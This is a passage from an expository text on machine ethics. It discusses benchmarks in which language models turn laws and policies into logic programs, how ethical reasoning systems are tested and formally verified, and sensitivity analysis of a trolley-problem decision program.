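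Some apparent errors were improvements. Under the code, customers receive certain information if they are unhappy with a timeframe or ask for urgent treatment. The expert rules covered only the unhappy customers, and the scoring penalised models that covered both. Horner and colleagues also found that the models' output varied even with settings meant to keep it constant. A new translation of the same passage may therefore contain different mistakes, so a programmer who reviews a translation should store it.

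*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. In each task, the model receives the rules and the facts and writes a program in Prolog, a widely used logic-programming language. A Prolog system then runs the program. The next table gives the best scores of eight general-purpose models on small sets of difficult tasks, with and without a program.

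| Difficult tasks | Number | Best with Prolog | Best without | Main error in the programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax owed | 35 | 44.4 | 41.2 | wrong facts |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 90.8 | 37.8 | arithmetic |
| Whether a claim about tax is correct | 30 | 52.7 | 70.0 | wrong rule |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 65.9 | 71.5 | wrong rule |
| Housing law | 78 | 46.8 | 32.1 | wrong rule |

The scores for tax owed and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers. The other three are macro-F1 scores, which weight each possible answer equally. Random guessing would score about 50 if both answers were equally common. The last column covers tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt.

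Writing a program helped most with baggage fees, but only after the models had seen worked examples. Without examples, o3's score fell from 90.8% to 18.5%. On housing law, more than 90% of the persistent failures came from applying the wrong rule. Many of the faulty programs ran normally and returned a wrong answer, which is worse than a crash because nothing warns the user.

These scores are not reliable estimates of how often a current model would mistranslate an ordinary policy. Dou and colleagues chose the tasks for their difficulty, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The sets are also small, so the 95% interval around the 44.4% for tax owed runs from about 29% to 60%. Finally, the models had to translate the law again for every case, whereas a nursing home could have a model translate its policy once and then correct the result.

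Moral principles leave more to interpretation than baggage fees do. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype that gives a person control over that interpretation. An expert describes the planning problem and picks principles such as beneficence and privacy. A language model drafts specific rules, which the expert reviews and ranks before a planner uses them. This seems a sensible division of work, although it's easier to reject a bad rule than to notice a missing one, such as the rule that complaints must stay open.

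### Testing and proving

Until 2020, researchers did little to evaluate the programs they built. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on ethical machines and found that more than half reported no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were divided about equally between tests and formal proofs. Few papers released their code, and the field had no benchmarks. The survey lists the 2012 paper by Han and colleagues under "face validity", meaning that they found the results of some examples reasonable. The Footbridge table also looked reasonable, but it contained errors.

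Later tests are often larger, as with SocialBot's 1,536 dialogues. The immigration tasks in *DeonticBench* are a stronger test because their answers come from real appeal decisions rather than from the researchers. This progress is mostly in law and policy, where outsiders have already decided the cases.

Comparing a program's verdicts with people's shows which answers people reject. Tolmeijer and colleagues list systems the Andersons published in 2006 and 2014 among those tested against experts. But agreement doesn't prove a verdict right. Their survey gives the example of slavery, which most people in many places once accepted. Verdicts can be checked against the law instead, but the law permits most lies.

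A program can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that such a system is unreliable in new situations, and that tests should therefore score the reasoning as well as the answer. The reference programs in *DeonticBench* could have this problem, because language models wrote them and Dou and colleagues kept every one that ran and gave the correct final answer. On a yes-or-no question, a program that applies the wrong statute has a good chance of passing.

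The choice of test cases also matters. Dou and colleagues drew their sample from immigration appeals, of which officials accepted only about 20%. A program that dismissed every appeal would agree with about 80% of those decisions, so the researchers used equal numbers of accepted and dismissed appeals. Small tests are weak evidence even when the cases are well chosen. A program that is wrong in 14% of cases has about a one in twenty chance of judging twenty random cases correctly.

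Formal verification can cover cases that nobody thought to test. A model checker examines every state that a model of the agent can reach, and a theorem prover tries to derive a required property from a description of the agent. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, explains some of the limits. A programmer often has to rewrite the agent, at least partly by hand, in the checker's own language, and the new version may not match the original. There can be too many states to check. An agent that learns new rules after the check may no longer have the property that was verified.

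Costantini therefore proposes that agents also check themselves while they run. At set intervals, the agent tests conditions that its designer considers important and takes countermeasures if one fails. This suits a robot whose rules keep changing, but the designer still has to think of the right conditions.

A proof also doesn't show that the program's numbers are correct. A theorem prover could establish that Hank's program never throws the switch unless watching would lead to more than one expected death, and the proof would be valid even if every probability in the program were wrong.

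### Finding a wrong number

Suppose Hank's program compares expected deaths, as the repaired version does. It calculates 3.2 deaths if he watches, so he throws the switch and kills one man. Records then show that people on this track get help 95% of the time and that only 10% of those who get help die. Each person's risk was therefore 0.145, and watching would have led to about 0.7 expected deaths, fewer than the one he caused, so by the program's own standard Hank should have watched.

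A trace of the verdict would lead a reviewer to the line that sets the chance of help at 3/5. Each step follows correctly from the one before, so the reviewer would need the records to know that this line was wrong. The trace also has to reach the reviewer intact. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats checking a decision and checking its explanation as separate tasks. This distinction matters if a language model rewrites the trace in ordinary English, because the rewrite could introduce errors.

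Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers deserve the effort of finding records. The programmer changes the numbers within a plausible range and sees whether the decision changes. For Hank, the results look like this:

| Chance of getting help | Chance of dying if helped | Expected deaths if Hank watches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | throw switch |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 | throw switch |
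| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.3 | throw switch |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | watch |

Changing either number alone makes no difference to the decision, but changing both reverses it. A programmer who varied one number at a time would wrongly conclude that the decision was safe.

Sensitivity analysis also doesn't test whatever the programmer doesn't vary, including the formula. Under the 2012 rule, Hank's choice changes once each person's risk of death passes about 0.72. Someone could find that threshold exactly without noticing that the rule leaves out every outcome in which fewer than five people die.

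Even a little data can narrow the range. If people got help in six of ten similar accidents, a standard 95% interval for the chance of help runs from 0.31 to 0.83. Hank should throw the switch for any value in that range, provided that 0.4 is the right chance of dying after getting help. Ian's case is harder because nobody has records of how often a man shoved off a bridge lands near a switch and survives to throw it.
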